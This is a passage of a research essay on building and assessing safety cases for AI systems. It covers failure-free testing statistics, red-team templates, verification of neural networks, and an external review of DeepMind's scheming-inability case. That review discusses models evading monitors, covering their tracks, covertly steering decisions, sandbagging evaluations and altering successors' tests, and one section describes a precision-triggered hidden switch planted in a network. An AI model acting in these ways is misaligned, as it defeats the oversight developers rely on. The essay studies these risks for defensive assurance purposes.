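When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. It would need to run for a billion hours without failure to have an even chance of lasting another billion. That test would take more than 100,000 years with a single copy. An observer can draw a stronger conclusion from a shorter test only by starting with strong beliefs about the program, and Littlewood and Strigini found that the usual grounds for such beliefs, such as the developer's past successes, were also too weak.

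Butler and Finelli of NASA came to the same view in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated that if a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, 10,000 copies running in parallel would take 114 years on average to produce one failure. They made an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. A program that receives one input a day, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, would need 1.3 years of testing.

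Many AI agents are closer to this exception than to a flight computer. Suppose the developers of the e-mail agent want to show that it leaks in fewer than one message in a million. The rule of three requires three million messages without a leak, which 10,000 copies could process in five hours at one message a minute each. The main difficulty is then making the messages independent and realistic and detecting every leak. If the scoring program catches only half of the leaks, the upper bound on the leak rate doubles. If it stops checking once the guard has passed a draft, as in the earlier example, running more messages will not reveal leaks that happen after that point.

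In a retrospective newsletter article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed that cheaper computing had made very long tests possible, so doubts about the test equipment and the scoring had become more important. They also denied reports that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can support. In their view, testing always supports a claim at a particular level of confidence, and the limit differs from system to system.

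### Putting a null result into a safety case

In GSN or CAE, that pair becomes a narrow claim with its conditions attached. Suppose testers run 520 independent attack sessions on version 2 of the e-mail agent and see no leak.

| Content | In GSN | In CAE |
|---|---|---|
| In sessions of this kind, version 2 leaks private data less than 0.58% of the time (95% confidence) | Goal | Claim |
| Version and permissions; how testers chose the attacks; what counts as one session and as a leak | Context | Explanatory text |
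| At a higher rate, a clean result would have been less than 5% likely | Justification | Argument |
| Report on the 520 sessions | Solution | Evidence |
| The sessions were independent, the scoring catches leaks, and the testers can find leaks that exist | Separate confidence argument | Subclaims that support the argument |

A confidence argument gives the reasons for trusting the evidence and the inference from it to the claim. It includes the positive control, the correlation between related sessions, and a check of the scoring program against leaks that people have confirmed. A reviewer who doubts one of these can attach a defeater to it without disputing the arithmetic.

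The developers have to state in the parent goal how many leaks are tolerable. If the agent faces 10,000 such attacks a year, a leak rate just under the bound would mean about 57 leaks a year. To support a goal of no more than one leak a year, they would need almost 30,000 clean sessions. The claim also covers only "sessions of this kind", and Kaur found that the prompts in two public test sets differ measurably from ordinary users' queries.

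Kaur proposes that developers complete a reporting form for each category of harm before putting the result into a safety case. The form records the number of trials and failures, the trial unit, the number of responses per prompt, the correlation within families, both success rates and the control used to measure q₁, the likelihood ratio, and the strongest claim the result supports. If developers suspect that the failure is too rare for any feasible test to detect, they should say so and name the other evidence they rely on. Developers should already have most of this information, but in nine public reports on frontier models, Kaur found only one harm rate with exact numbers of both failures and trials.

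### A template for a particular deployment

Chen's *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) attempts to provide a complete template for turning red-team results into a safety case for groups of AI agents that work together. Its experiments use a simple game in which three agents each hold some resources and decide how much to contribute to a common fund. If the fund falls short, a rule determines which agent is eliminated. Chen varied only this rule, running 33,924 games across 228 starting positions and seven AI models.

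The wording of the rule had a large effect. In single-round games with GPT-5.1, the poorest agent was eliminated 81% of the time when the rule named it as the target. When Chen deleted the sentence naming the target but left the rule in force, the figure fell to 22%. In three-round games without that sentence, it was 65%, because the agents worked out the rule from the first elimination. The safest rule also differed between AI models, so Chen argues that developers have to repeat the tests for their own agents and setting.

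The template starts from a hazard, which is that the group fails together or pushes its losses onto a vulnerable member because of the rule. Five claims address it:

- The developers have measured the setting and fixed the version of the AI models.
- They have described the rule in standard terms, such as whether it names a target.
- The rule avoids the conditions that the red team found hazardous.
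- In trials of the actual deployment, the rates of collapse and exploitation stay within stated budgets.
- The developers monitor the remaining risks after release.

The template also lists defeaters, including secret communication between agents and differences between the trials and real use. Any change to the AI models, prompts or rule requires repeating the tests.

This is more specific than most advice on red teaming, and it ties the result to one version and one setting, as a null result requires. But the template compares the estimated rates with the budgets and has no rule for the number of trials. Chen's own experiments used four to six games for each combination of rule and starting position. If a developer saw no exploitation in four games, the estimated rate would be zero and the rule would pass any budget, although the 95% upper bound would be 53%. Comparing the upper bound with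 the budget would fix this, and a budget of 5% would then require 59 games without exploitation.

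## The view that tests of behaviour cannot carry a high-stakes safety case

A 5% failure rate may be tolerable in a game about a common fund, but if one failure could kill people or cost billions, the tolerable rate is far lower than any practical number of tests can demonstrate. Engineers who work on the dependability of critical systems therefore argue that such a safety case cannot rest mainly on tests of an AI model's behaviour, however carefully someone calculates the strength of that evidence.

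### Understanding as well as testing

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, start from the rule in classical safety engineering that the people who vouch for a critical component must understand its behaviour almost completely. Engineers who test flight software already have its requirements, design and code, and they use the tests to check what they think they know. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this level of understanding infeasible for components built by machine learning. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) explain that a safety case cannot make up for this lack of understanding, because it only sets out reasons for safety that must already exist in the system's design.

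A little arithmetic shows how much understanding can add. Let q be a reviewer's confidence, from design and analysis, that a component has no dangerous fault at all, and let p be its failure rate per use if it does have one. The chance of n uses without a failure is

q + (1 − q)(1 − p)ⁿ

If q is 0.9, the chance of no failures never falls below 90%, however long the component stays in use. If q is zero, that chance depends entirely on p. About 3,000 clean tests are still just consistent with a failure rate of one in a thousand, and at that rate the chance of 10,000 uses without a failure is about one in 22,000. Nobody has good grounds for assigning a high q to a large language model.

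Bloomfield and Rushby also deny that AI benchmarks are statistically valid tests. To estimate how often a system will fail in use, testers need cases in the same proportions as users produce them, and few benchmarks are built that way.

Bloomfield and Rushby would trust the AI model as little as possible and guard it with several layers of simpler components, some of them conventional software that engineers can fully analyse. They contrast this "dependability" perspective with the "trustworthy" perspective, which tries to assure the model itself. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they complain that attention is shifting from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", which they think is the wrong direction. For the e-mail agent, they would put most of the effort into the guard and the permissions.

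This works well for recipients but less well for message text. A guard that has to detect a paraphrase of a private letter probably needs an AI model. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge the same difficulty for self-driving cars, whose guards need machine learning to detect other vehicles. They accept that such systems need both perspectives, and suggest using several different AI components to reduce the trust placed in each.

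Evidence about how people built and run the system matters too. Feakins and colleagues criticise an influential framework for tying the safety case to a "deployment window", which separates the decision to release a model from earlier decisions about how to train it. They also object to the suggestion that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for less capable systems. In their view, a safe organisation matters more when the system is more capable and opaque.

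### DeepMind's argument about scheming

A safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that Google DeepMind released in 2025, illustrates the dispute. It appears in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, which Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at DeepMind published in May of that year. The safety case concerns scheming, in which an AI model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. It is an inability argument, which claims only that the model could not cause severe harm if its aims were bad and leaves open whether they are good.

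The argument concerns two abilities. Stealth is the ability to get around oversight without being noticed. Situational awareness is the ability to understand and make use of facts about oneself and one's surroundings, such as how the developer has set up the system. Let H mean that the model can cause severe harm, S that it has the stealth of the most skilled humans, and A that it has at least basic situational awareness. The two branches of the argument are then

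H → (S ∧ A)

¬S ∨ ¬A

and it follows that ¬H. In words: severe harm requires both abilities, the model lacks at least one of them, and so it cannot cause severe harm.

The argument is valid, so critics have to dispute its premises. To support the first premise, the DeepMind researchers cite other work on situational awareness and compare AI models to employees. They argue that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their companies, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to succeed. To support the second, they ran five evaluations of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. None of the frontier models they tested showed a concerning level of either ability.

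They also listed defeaters to their own case, more openly than most developers do:

- An AI model might cause harm through some other superhuman skill, such as coding that no reviewer can follow. It might also act too fast for oversight, or have more opportunities than an employee.
- Oversight of AI may be weaker than oversight of people, because there is too much AI-written code to review or because strict oversight costs too much.
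- The evaluations may be too hard or too specific, so a model could fail them and still be able to sabotage code or research.
- The results may understate the model's abilities, because of poor prompting, later improvements to its tools, or deliberate underperformance.
- The human scores used for comparison came from very few people and varied widely.

The authors considered these doubts important but expected the safety case to hold for the near future.

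### What the reviewers found in the evaluations

In April 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, roughly four person-months in total, and had little contact with DeepMind. They used Assurance 2.0 and the CAE notation. Bloomfield helped to create Assurance 2.0, so the review applies the dependability view to a new case but does not independently confirm that view.

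The reviewers looked at what each evaluation tests and how much a poor score reveals.

| Evaluation | What the model has to do | Reviewers' judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Cover your tracks | Take an opportunity for subversion and remove the traces | Informative: Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly at a task that combines several covert skills |
| Classifier evasion | Word forbidden content so that a monitor misses it | Informative: Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly against an active monitor |
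| Strategic rule breaking | Plan covert rule-breaking over many steps | Limited: a model that plans badly would also fail |
| Oversight pattern | Work out a pattern in the oversight | Weak as a test of stealth |
| Decision sabotage | Steer a person towards a bad decision unnoticed | Weak as a test of stealth: it also depends on persuasion and on how rushed the person is |
| Situational awareness, eleven tasks | In nine tasks, notice that a configuration file is in the way and change it | Narrow: about three distinct tests |

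In the decision sabotage evaluation, current models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection. The review is slightly inconsistent about the results of this evaluation and the one on oversight patterns. It describes them as barely informative about stealth in one appendix, but counts them as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim in another.

### Confirmation measures

To decide how strongly these results support the safety case, two of the reviewers turned to confirmation measures, which express how far evidence justifies a claim. High confidence in a claim is not enough, because the reviewer may have had it before seeing the evidence. A measure that Bloomfield and Rushby attribute to Keynes therefore compares confidence before and after:

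log [P(C | E) / P(C)]

where C is the claim and E the evidence. A reviewer who goes from 95% to 96% confidence has learned almost nothing from the tests, while one who goes from 50% to 80% has learned a good deal, although the second reviewer ends up less confident.

Another measure comes from Good, who used it with Turing to break codes in the Second World War:

log [P(E | C) / P(E | ¬C)]

For a claim of safety, this is the logarithm of the reciprocal of the likelihood ratio. Bloomfield and Rushby see value in using several measures, because the reviewer must make a different judgement for each, and inconsistencies between the judgements can expose a mistake.

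Suppose Gemini 2.5 Pro fails to cover its tracks in a test. This could support a narrow claim, that the model cannot reliably do tasks like the one tested, or a broad claim, that it would lack the stealth to cause severe harm in use. Either claim, if true, might make the failure 95% likely. If the narrow claim is false, the failure might be only 20% likely. If the broad claim is false, it might still be 60% likely, because the model might be stealthy enough only with tools and memory that the test left out. With these invented figures, someone who began with 50% confidence in each claim would end with 83% in the narrow claim and only 61% in the broad one.

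The same approach shows why repeating similar tests adds little. If a reviewer has accepted evidence E₁, then further evidence E₂ multiplies confidence in the claim by

P(E₂ | C ∧ E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

After a model has failed eight tasks that involve a configuration file, it will probably fail the ninth whether or not the broad claim is true. If a reviewer puts the probability of a ninth failure at 99% assuming the claim is true and 97% overall, seeing that failure raises their confidence in the claim by only about 2% of its previous value. Evidence raises confidence most when it would be unlikely if the claim were false.

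Barrett and colleagues applied this reasoning using three criteria: whether the tasks are a reasonable stand-in for the ability in question (proxy validity), whether the model clearly did badly at them (performance), and whether doing badly at them means being unable to do harm in the real deployment (transfer). They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks robust, top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks such stealth in deployment. They found the same two levels of support for the corresponding claims about situational awareness.

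They used five grades, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, instead of numbers. The probabilities would have been highly subjective, and the tests overlapped. Most importantly, a more exact way of adding up the scores would not settle the dispute, which was about whether the tests measure the right thing and whether the results transfer. The two reviewers who did the weighing found the exercise useful because it made them examine the evidence from several angles, but they did not find its output directly useful.

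### From something measured to something useful

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend moving from evidence to a useful claim in two steps. The evidence first supports a claim about what was measured, and a separate argument then leads from that to the useful claim. Their example of the danger of combining the steps comes from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its aircraft. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage.

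But the measurements covered only planes that had survived. Planes could survive heavy damage to the fuselage, while most of those with badly damaged engines had not returned. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore recommended armour for the engines. The bullet holes had been counted accurately, but the inference from damage to survival was mistaken.

DeepMind found that Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than people on certain tasks, and its safety case claims on that basis that the model lacks the stealth to do severe harm when deployed. Barrett and colleagues object that the safety case gives no argument linking the results to its claims. In their own description, a realistic deployment has eleven components, including tools, memory, monitors and human reviewers. The evaluations tested only the central AI model.

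The others could provide some of what the model lacks. A prompt may tell it about its surroundings, so it does not have to work them out. The software that runs the agent may let it string together harmless-looking steps, none of which would alarm a monitor. If such help makes either ability sufficient for severe harm, DeepMind's first premise has to become

H → (S ∨ A)

and the developer then has to show that the model lacks both abilities, where the published argument needs it to lack only one. The reviewers recommend that change.

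### The counter-case and the incidents

Among the reviewers' three counter-cases, the one on evaluations contains six objections:

- The model may have underperformed on purpose, and the safety case has no argument to exclude this.
- The tasks on situational awareness cover too little.
- Only two of the five stealth evaluations give meaningful support.
- Testing an opaque system from outside cannot establish the very low failure rates that claims about severe harm typically require. Tests of stealth also stop working once a model is stealthy enough to beat them.
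- A model that fails a task may have understood its situation and chosen not to act on it.
- The safety case does not explain why tests of behaviour are enough on their own, without analysis, design reasons, operating experience or evidence about process.

The reviewers think any one of these, if strong enough, would undermine the claim. The last seems the most serious, because better tests would not resolve it. Their criticism that DeepMind gave no proof that the model did not underperform deliberately is weaker, since no set of evaluations could provide that proof. They also say that the counter-cases do not show that severe harm will occur, only that the safety case has not justified its conclusion.

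They support their objection to the first premise with two incidents. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, people under ordinary oversight made one bad change, without any deception, to a system with far-reaching effects. This contradicts the premise that such people cannot cause severe harm.

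CrowdStrike is a good counterexample, but Knight Capital is not, because it lost less than half of the $1 billion that the reviewers counted as severe financial harm. They chose that threshold themselves, as DeepMind had not defined severe harm. The Société Générale scandal, added in an appendix, fits even worse, because the trader hid enormous positions behind fictitious trades. DeepMind could reply that its text is about deliberate harm and that CrowdStrike caused its outage by accident. This helps only partly, because an AI model trying to cause the same outage would need to get one plausible change past a reviewer, which takes some stealth but hardly that of the most skilled humans.

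A second counter-case is that the comparison between AI models and employees does not hold. A third is that evidence about the product is not enough without evidence about the organisation. For example, an AI model that helps to write the company's software might be able to alter the evaluations that its successors must pass.

### Seven claims at 99.3%

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* shows how demanding such arguments are even when nobody disputes their structure. It takes a template for arguing that an AI model cannot help with serious cyberattacks and expands the claim that the developer will detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. This claim depends on three smaller ones, that the developer will detect the attack within one day, update the safety case within five, and shut the model down within one. Each needs evidence and a reason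 to think the evidence applies, and the argument also assumes that the steps follow one another without delay, which makes seven components in total.

If the components are independent and each has probability p, confidence in the whole is p⁷. For 95% overall, p has to be about 99.3%. A more cautious method subtracts the seven doubts from 1:

1 − 7(1 − p) = 0.95

This also gives 99.3%. The study lists independence as an assumption of both methods, but the cautious method does not need it, because the chance that at least one component fails is never more than the sum of their separate chances of failing. With the study's less favourable illustrative figures, multiplying gave a confidence of 20%, and the cautious method gave less than zero, which counts as zero.

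A complete safety case has many more parts. If ten independent parts of this size each reached 95%, confidence in all ten would be about 60%. The study expresses doubt that anyone could reach 99.3% for a claim such as the one about the shutdown, which requires predicting whether executives would switch off a profitable product.

This calculation is partly unfair to careful authors. Splitting a vague claim into five precise ones makes the argument easier to check, but it lowers the score because each of the five adds its own doubt. The study acknowledges this, and adds that separate lines of support for the same claim could raise confidence.

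Its attempt to estimate how likely the template's defeaters are to be valid is less convincing. GPT-4o mini, playing 50 experts, gave seven of the eight defeaters probabilities between 62% and 73%, including 68% for the objection that combined scores miss real abilities. The estimates varied little from run to run, but 50 copies of one small model are likely to share its mistakes. The researchers had checked the method on 100 forecasting questions about world events, which are quite different from questions about safety evidence.

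### Thresholds, margins and expiry dates

Developers who rely on evaluations can reasonably reply that they claim less than their critics suppose. Each round of tests covers only a limited period, and they expect to test again. DeepMind, for example, sets an alert threshold below the capability level it considers critical. If a model stays under the alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that models developed before the next regular round of tests will stay under the critical level.

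Suppose the alert threshold is a score of 40, the critical level is 60, and scores rise by at most 5 points a month. A model just under the alert threshold then leaves a margin of

(60 − 40) / 5 = 4 months

A margin like this allows for some error in the tests. If they understate the model's ability by 10 points, two months still remain. A developer can widen the margin by lowering the alert threshold or testing more often.

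Inability arguments are also meant to have a limited role. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, they may be adequate while models are at the lower levels of criticality, but developers will probably need stronger arguments as capabilities grow, beginning with arguments that controls would contain a dangerous model. The dependability engineers similarly demand more evidence where more is at stake. The paper also notes that a developer can make a more modest claim, such as a limit on the probability of a given loss, and hold it with greater confidence.

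DeepMind's publication is a research paper, and Barrett and colleagues could not establish whether the company had relied on it in deciding to release Gemini 2.5 Pro. They judged it by the standards for a release decision, which are harsh for an exploratory argument. They praised its clear structure and attributed its gaps to the state of the field.

The reply is persuasive for a model that falls far short of the danger level and has few permissions. It is much weaker for the deployment in DeepMind's safety case. The safety case describes the deployment only as "internal", which could mean one laboratory or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use. The reviewers rated the stakes as high because the possible harm is severe, many systems may be exposed to it, and nobody knows how well people could intervene.

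The margin also depends on how fast the model improves, and developers are deliberately improving the relevant abilities. An agent that understands its surroundings and plans well is more useful, but may also be better at scheming. New tools or a longer memory can suddenly improve both abilities without any change to the model. The reviewers therefore want the safety case to list the changes that would invalidate it, as well as an expiry date.

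DeepMind's safety case covered the immediate successors of the tested models for four months. The review took six people three months of part-time work, so even if they had started on the day of publication, they would have finished with only one month of that period left.

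## Do results on tested inputs hold for the inputs met in use?

The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case found moderate support for a claim about the tested tasks but only weak support for the same claim about deployment. People with different views of failure evidence first disagree about this step from tested inputs to the inputs met in use. Those who calculate how strongly a test without failures supports a claim have to assume that its inputs resemble those met in use, which the dependability engineers doubt. Research on adversarial examples is the best place to examine the disagreement, because researchers there can state exactly which untested inputs a result covers.

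### Attack searches and verifiers

A neural network is locally robust at an input x if every input within a distance ε of x gets the same correct output:

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε → f(x′) = y

where f(x′) is the network's output for x′ and y is the correct output for x. The distance is usually the largest change to any single number in the input. For an image, an ε of 2/255 lets each colour value move up or down by two of its 255 steps. The output has to be correct as well as constant. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, give the example of a classifier that answers "dog" to everything, which is perfectly stable and quite unreliable.

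A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, so even this small neighbourhood contains up to about 10²¹⁴⁷ images, too many to test. An attack search, like the one on the supplier's message, starts at x, tries some of the other images, and ends with a counterexample or with nothing. A neural-network verifier calculates limits on the output for the whole neighbourhood, and ends with a proof, a counterexample or a timeout.

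A small example shows why verifiers can time out. Suppose the input is a single number x between 0 and 1. The network's margin, the score of the correct answer minus the score of the wrong one, is 0.6 + u − v, where two parts of the network compute u and v. Both equal x, so the true margin is always 0.6. A verifier that bounds u and v separately can show only that the margin is at least 0.6 + 0 − 1 = −0.4, which doesn't rule out a wrong answer. It therefore splits the range in half. For x up to 0.5, the margin is at least 0.6 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.1, and for larger x it is at least 0.6 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.1. Both bounds are positive, which proves that the network's answer is correct for every x in the range. A real network may need so many splits that the verifier runs out of time.

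*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for six image classifiers trained for provable robustness. With 1,000 seconds per problem, a leading verifier failed to resolve 2,994 of 60,000 problems. One classifier labelled 83.5% of its test images correctly, but the verifier could prove local robustness at a perturbation radius of 2/255 for only 66.0% and timed out on 6.6%.

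### Replaying a counterexample, trusting a proof

In the competition, a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for an incorrect one. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so when tools disagree, they put the burden of proof on the tool that reports a counterexample. They run the network on the input that tool submitted, and if the output violates the requirement, they accept the counterexample, and the tools that reported a proof were wrong.

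Anyone with the network can repeat this check without knowing how the tool found the input. A reported proof, like any result that finds no failure, gives a reviewer no input to rerun. The reviewer has to trust the tool, its settings and its arithmetic, unless the tool also writes out the proof in a form that a separate program can check. Ladner and colleagues list such checkable proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

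Even replaying a counterexample can leave its validity unclear, because computers round numbers. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limits by a small amount. A requirement can hold exactly but fail when loosened slightly, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. In 2026 the organisers allowed no tolerance on the input. A tool kept its points if its counterexample breached the requirement only with an output tolerance of 0.0001, but that counterexample could not overturn another tool's proof.

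α,β-CROWN, the winner among the thirteen tools, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 of them with proofs. The organisers list one of its answers as incorrect or lacking a counterexample. They list none for the runner-up, Vibecheck, whose code two researchers produced with Anthropic's Claude in two months. Agate had the most such answers, 955, partly because a last-minute bug spoiled its counterexamples.

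Replay exposed Agate's bug at once, but a false proof usually comes to light only if another tool finds a counterexample to the same problem. A clean record on proofs is therefore a null result, and how much it counts as evidence depends on how hard the other tools searched. SoundnessBench, a set of 60 problems, works like a positive control because some of its problems contain deliberately hidden counterexamples that standard attacks have difficulty finding. The organisers plan to explore using known answers like these to score tools.

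A tool can also report that a requirement holds without proving it. One entrant, SobolBox, does this when its sampling of the outputs suggests that the requirement holds, and its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". A safety case that cites "verification" should therefore name the tool and its method.

### When the arithmetic differs

A proof about a network that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold for the computer that runs it, because the computer rounds numbers. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 1, but a computer working from left to right in 32-bit floating point gets 0, because it cannot store 2²⁴ + 1 and rounds it down to 2²⁴. It gets 1 in 64-bit floating point, and in either precision if the order is changed to 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1.

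*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) warned that such rounding can invalidate the guarantees of verifiers that assume exact arithmetic. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that careful bounds on the exact result are not enough either. They took a network that reads handwritten digits and added a few neurons that compute sums like the one above. These neurons act as a hidden switch that can be triggered by a change in numerical precision. One version of the network read 98.11% of digits correctly in 64-bit precision and 0.11% in 32-bit.

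The altered networks were then tested with eight well-known verifiers in ten set-ups. None of the set-ups reliably detected the switch that depends on precision, and six also missed one that depends on the order of addition. In one software environment, the network with the order-dependent switch classified 0.11% of digits correctly when given them one at a time and 98.11% when given them in batches of ten.

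An attacker would have to build such a network on purpose, so the experiment shows that proofs can fail in this way but not how often they fail for ordinary networks. Szász and colleagues suggest fixing the environment and making the verifier follow its exact precision, rounding and order of operations. In GSN, the context of a proof should then include the hardware, precision and batch size as well as the network version.

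### What a proof or a failed attack covers

A proof of local robustness covers one kind of change, up to a fixed size, to one input. For example, it might show that a classifier recognises a photograph of a stop sign whenever each colour value changes by at most 2/255. That proof does not cover a shadow across the sign or a change in camera position, and another photograph would need its own proof. A failed attack covers less than a proof does, because it covers only the inputs that the attack method could reach from its starting points in the time it had.

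Dong and colleagues used three methods to check whether a network would misread inputs within a distance of 0.3 of the same handwritten digit. The results show that "no failure" can mean different things. An attack search found a misread version at a distance of 0.315, just outside this neighbourhood, but such searches do not always find the nearest one. A verifier could not determine whether the neighbourhood contained any errors. A statistical method based on random sampling estimated that the network would misread about 6 in 10¹⁹ of the inputs there.

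These results are compatible because the neighbourhood may contain a misread version that random noise would practically never produce but an attacker might find. The sampling result would be reassuring for a machine that sorts post, but much less so for one that checks cheques, because someone gains from a misread digit on a cheque.

### How far proofs reach towards language models

The largest network in the 2026 competition classifies photographs and has 138 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Some of its test problems allow only one pixel to change. Language models use transformers, a design that is harder to verify. A few years ago, two transformers that classify images were close to the limit of what the competition's verifiers could handle, and they are still used as test problems. They have two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, and they label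 only about 60% of images correctly.

The competition also includes small text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. One of them has to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The designers reworded a sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box, in 30 dimensions, that contains all the resulting lists. The verifier checks every point in the box, although many of those points correspond to no sentence. A new rewording may fall outside the box, so even a complete proof does not cover everything a user could type with the same meaning.

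*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends a related method to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. The method is meant to prove that very small numerical changes do not alter the model's choice of next token (a word or part of a word). Under one setting, an attack changed the choice for two inputs that the method had certified, so those certificates were false. Even a sound certificate would cover only one token after one input, while an agent writes thousands of tokens and reads new material at every step. Today's leading models are also far larger than GPT-2. For now, formal proofs about agents mostly cover their plans and gates, which a model checker can handle.

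### From neighbourhoods to a failure rate in use

Dong and colleagues propose a route from many local results to a claim about the whole system. They divide the possible inputs into cells, each small enough that all its inputs have the same correct output. The chance that the network gets the next input wrong is then

λ = w₁λ₁ + w₂λ₂ + … + wₘλₘ

where wᵢ is the chance that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the share of inputs in that cell that the network gets wrong. The weights together form the operational profile, a description of how often each kind of input occurs in use.

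Suppose the e-mail agent's developers add a small AI model that detects private text in outgoing messages. For simplicity, let all messages with private text fall into two cells. Short notes make up 95% of them, and the detector misses 0.1% of these. Long forwarded chains make up the other 5%, and it misses 4%. The failure rate in use is

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 4% = 0.295%

Long chains are rare but cause about two-thirds of the misses. A test set with equal numbers of short notes and long chains would have shown a failure rate of 2.05%, about seven times the rate in use, and one with only short notes would have shown 0.1%.

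Dong and colleagues set out the argument in CAE, with the steps of the calculation as subclaims and the assumptions as side-claims that need support of their own. For the detector it might look like this:

| Part of the case | Content | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The detector misses fewer than 0.5% of the messages with private text that it meets in use (95% confidence) | |
| Argument | Add up the failure rates of the cells, weighted by use, and allow for errors in the estimates | |
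| Subclaim | The cells cover every such message, and each cell has one correct output | Labelled messages from each cell |
| Subclaim | Short notes and long chains occur in a ratio of 95 to 5 | Mail logs from trial users |
| Subclaim | The detector misses 0.1% of short notes and 4% of long chains | Random samples, or proofs for parts of a cell |
| Subclaim | The margin of error is large enough | Statistical calculation |
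| Side-claim | The samples show each kind of message within a cell as often as it occurs in use | Comparison with the logs |

Developers can get a cell's failure rate from a proof if they count everything unproved as a failure. If a verifier proves that the detector works for 98% of the short notes, the cautious failure rate for that cell is 2%, and the total rises to 2.1%. (Dong and colleagues set the failure rate to the proved share of the cell, which must be a slip.) Such proofs are safe to use but may make a good network look far worse than it is.

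In one experiment with artificial data, Dong and colleagues divided a square into 62,500 cells. The cells' average failure rate was 0.30%, but it rose to 0.49% when each cell was weighted by how often its inputs occur in use, because the errors lay near the boundary between the two classes, where inputs were most common. Their upper bound on the weighted rate, 0.4899%, is probably too low. Their formula adds a multiple of the standard deviation, but the published numbers fit only if they added that multiple of the variance instead, or labelled the standard deviation as a variance. If the variance in their table is right, the bound should be about 0.88%.

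With photographs, the method reversed the ranking of two classifiers. An ordinary classifier got 8.5% of test images wrong, and one trained on adversarial examples got 16.3% wrong. Weighted by use and averaged over the neighbourhoods, the estimated failure rates were 31.5% for the ordinary classifier and 9.7% for the other. The reversal depends on assuming that all inputs within a cell are equally likely, which makes a heavily speckled photograph as common as a clean one. If the test images are typical of use, 8.5% is a fair estimate for the ordinary classifier, and 31.5% would apply only if the cameras were much noisier. Dong and colleagues accept that a safety case has to justify this assumption for its own application.

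They also had to leave out most cells, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. For photographs, they examined a sample of neighbourhoods around images they already had. A kind of input that nobody collected therefore gets no weight, however often it occurs in use.

More established guidance relies less on robustness. In AMLAS (Hawkins et al., 2021), a method for assuring machine learning in autonomous systems, developers translate the system's safety requirements into performance and robustness requirements for the model. They then verify the model against these requirements with tests, formal methods or both, and present the results in GSN. A robustness result supports the claim that the model meets one requirement, and the developers need a separate argument that the requirements suit the conditions of use. This avoids a doubtful calculation but gives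 no figure for how often the system will fail.

### Test prompts and real queries

There is some direct evidence on how far chatbot test inputs differ from those met in use. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and a similar test set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real chatbot queries. On a scale based on shared words, the average similarity was 0.18 between prompts from the test sets and 0.057 between those prompts and the real queries. A neural network that compares meanings gave 0.19 and 0.055. By other measures, the two test sets were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so similar results on both would not show that either represents real use.

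A test that rarely includes the inputs on which a system fails will probably find no failures. For example, a test with few long chains of forwarded messages could easily miss the failures of the agent that leaks only from such chains. Kaur concludes that a test that finds no failures sets no limit on failures in use unless the developers also assume something about how the tested inputs are related to those met in use.

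One such assumption is that no kind of input is more than c times as common in use as in the test. Each kind then contributes at most c times as much to the failure rate in use as to the rate in the test, and so

failure rate in use ≤ c × failure rate in the test

If 520 clean prompts put the test rate below 0.57% and c is 10, the rate in use is below 5.7%. If the test leaves out a kind of input that occurs in use, no value of c is large enough for the bound to hold.

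Kaur acknowledges that the comparison can't show how closely the test prompts resemble what real attackers send, because the 9,089 queries represent ordinary use, and a set of harmful requests is supposed to differ from ordinary traffic. Checking the resemblance would take a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none that is public. As Kaur argues, building one seems more useful than adding prompts to the existing test sets.

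### Evidence that would settle the question

Measurement could settle most of the dispute for ordinary use. The developers of the e-mail agent could record, with permission, what kinds of messages trial users handle, and weight the test results to match. They would have to keep measuring after release, because if long chains grew from 5% to 20% of the messages with private text, the same detector's failure rate would rise from 0.295% to 0.88%. Dong and colleagues likewise suggest updating the profile, and the safety case with it, as data from use come in.

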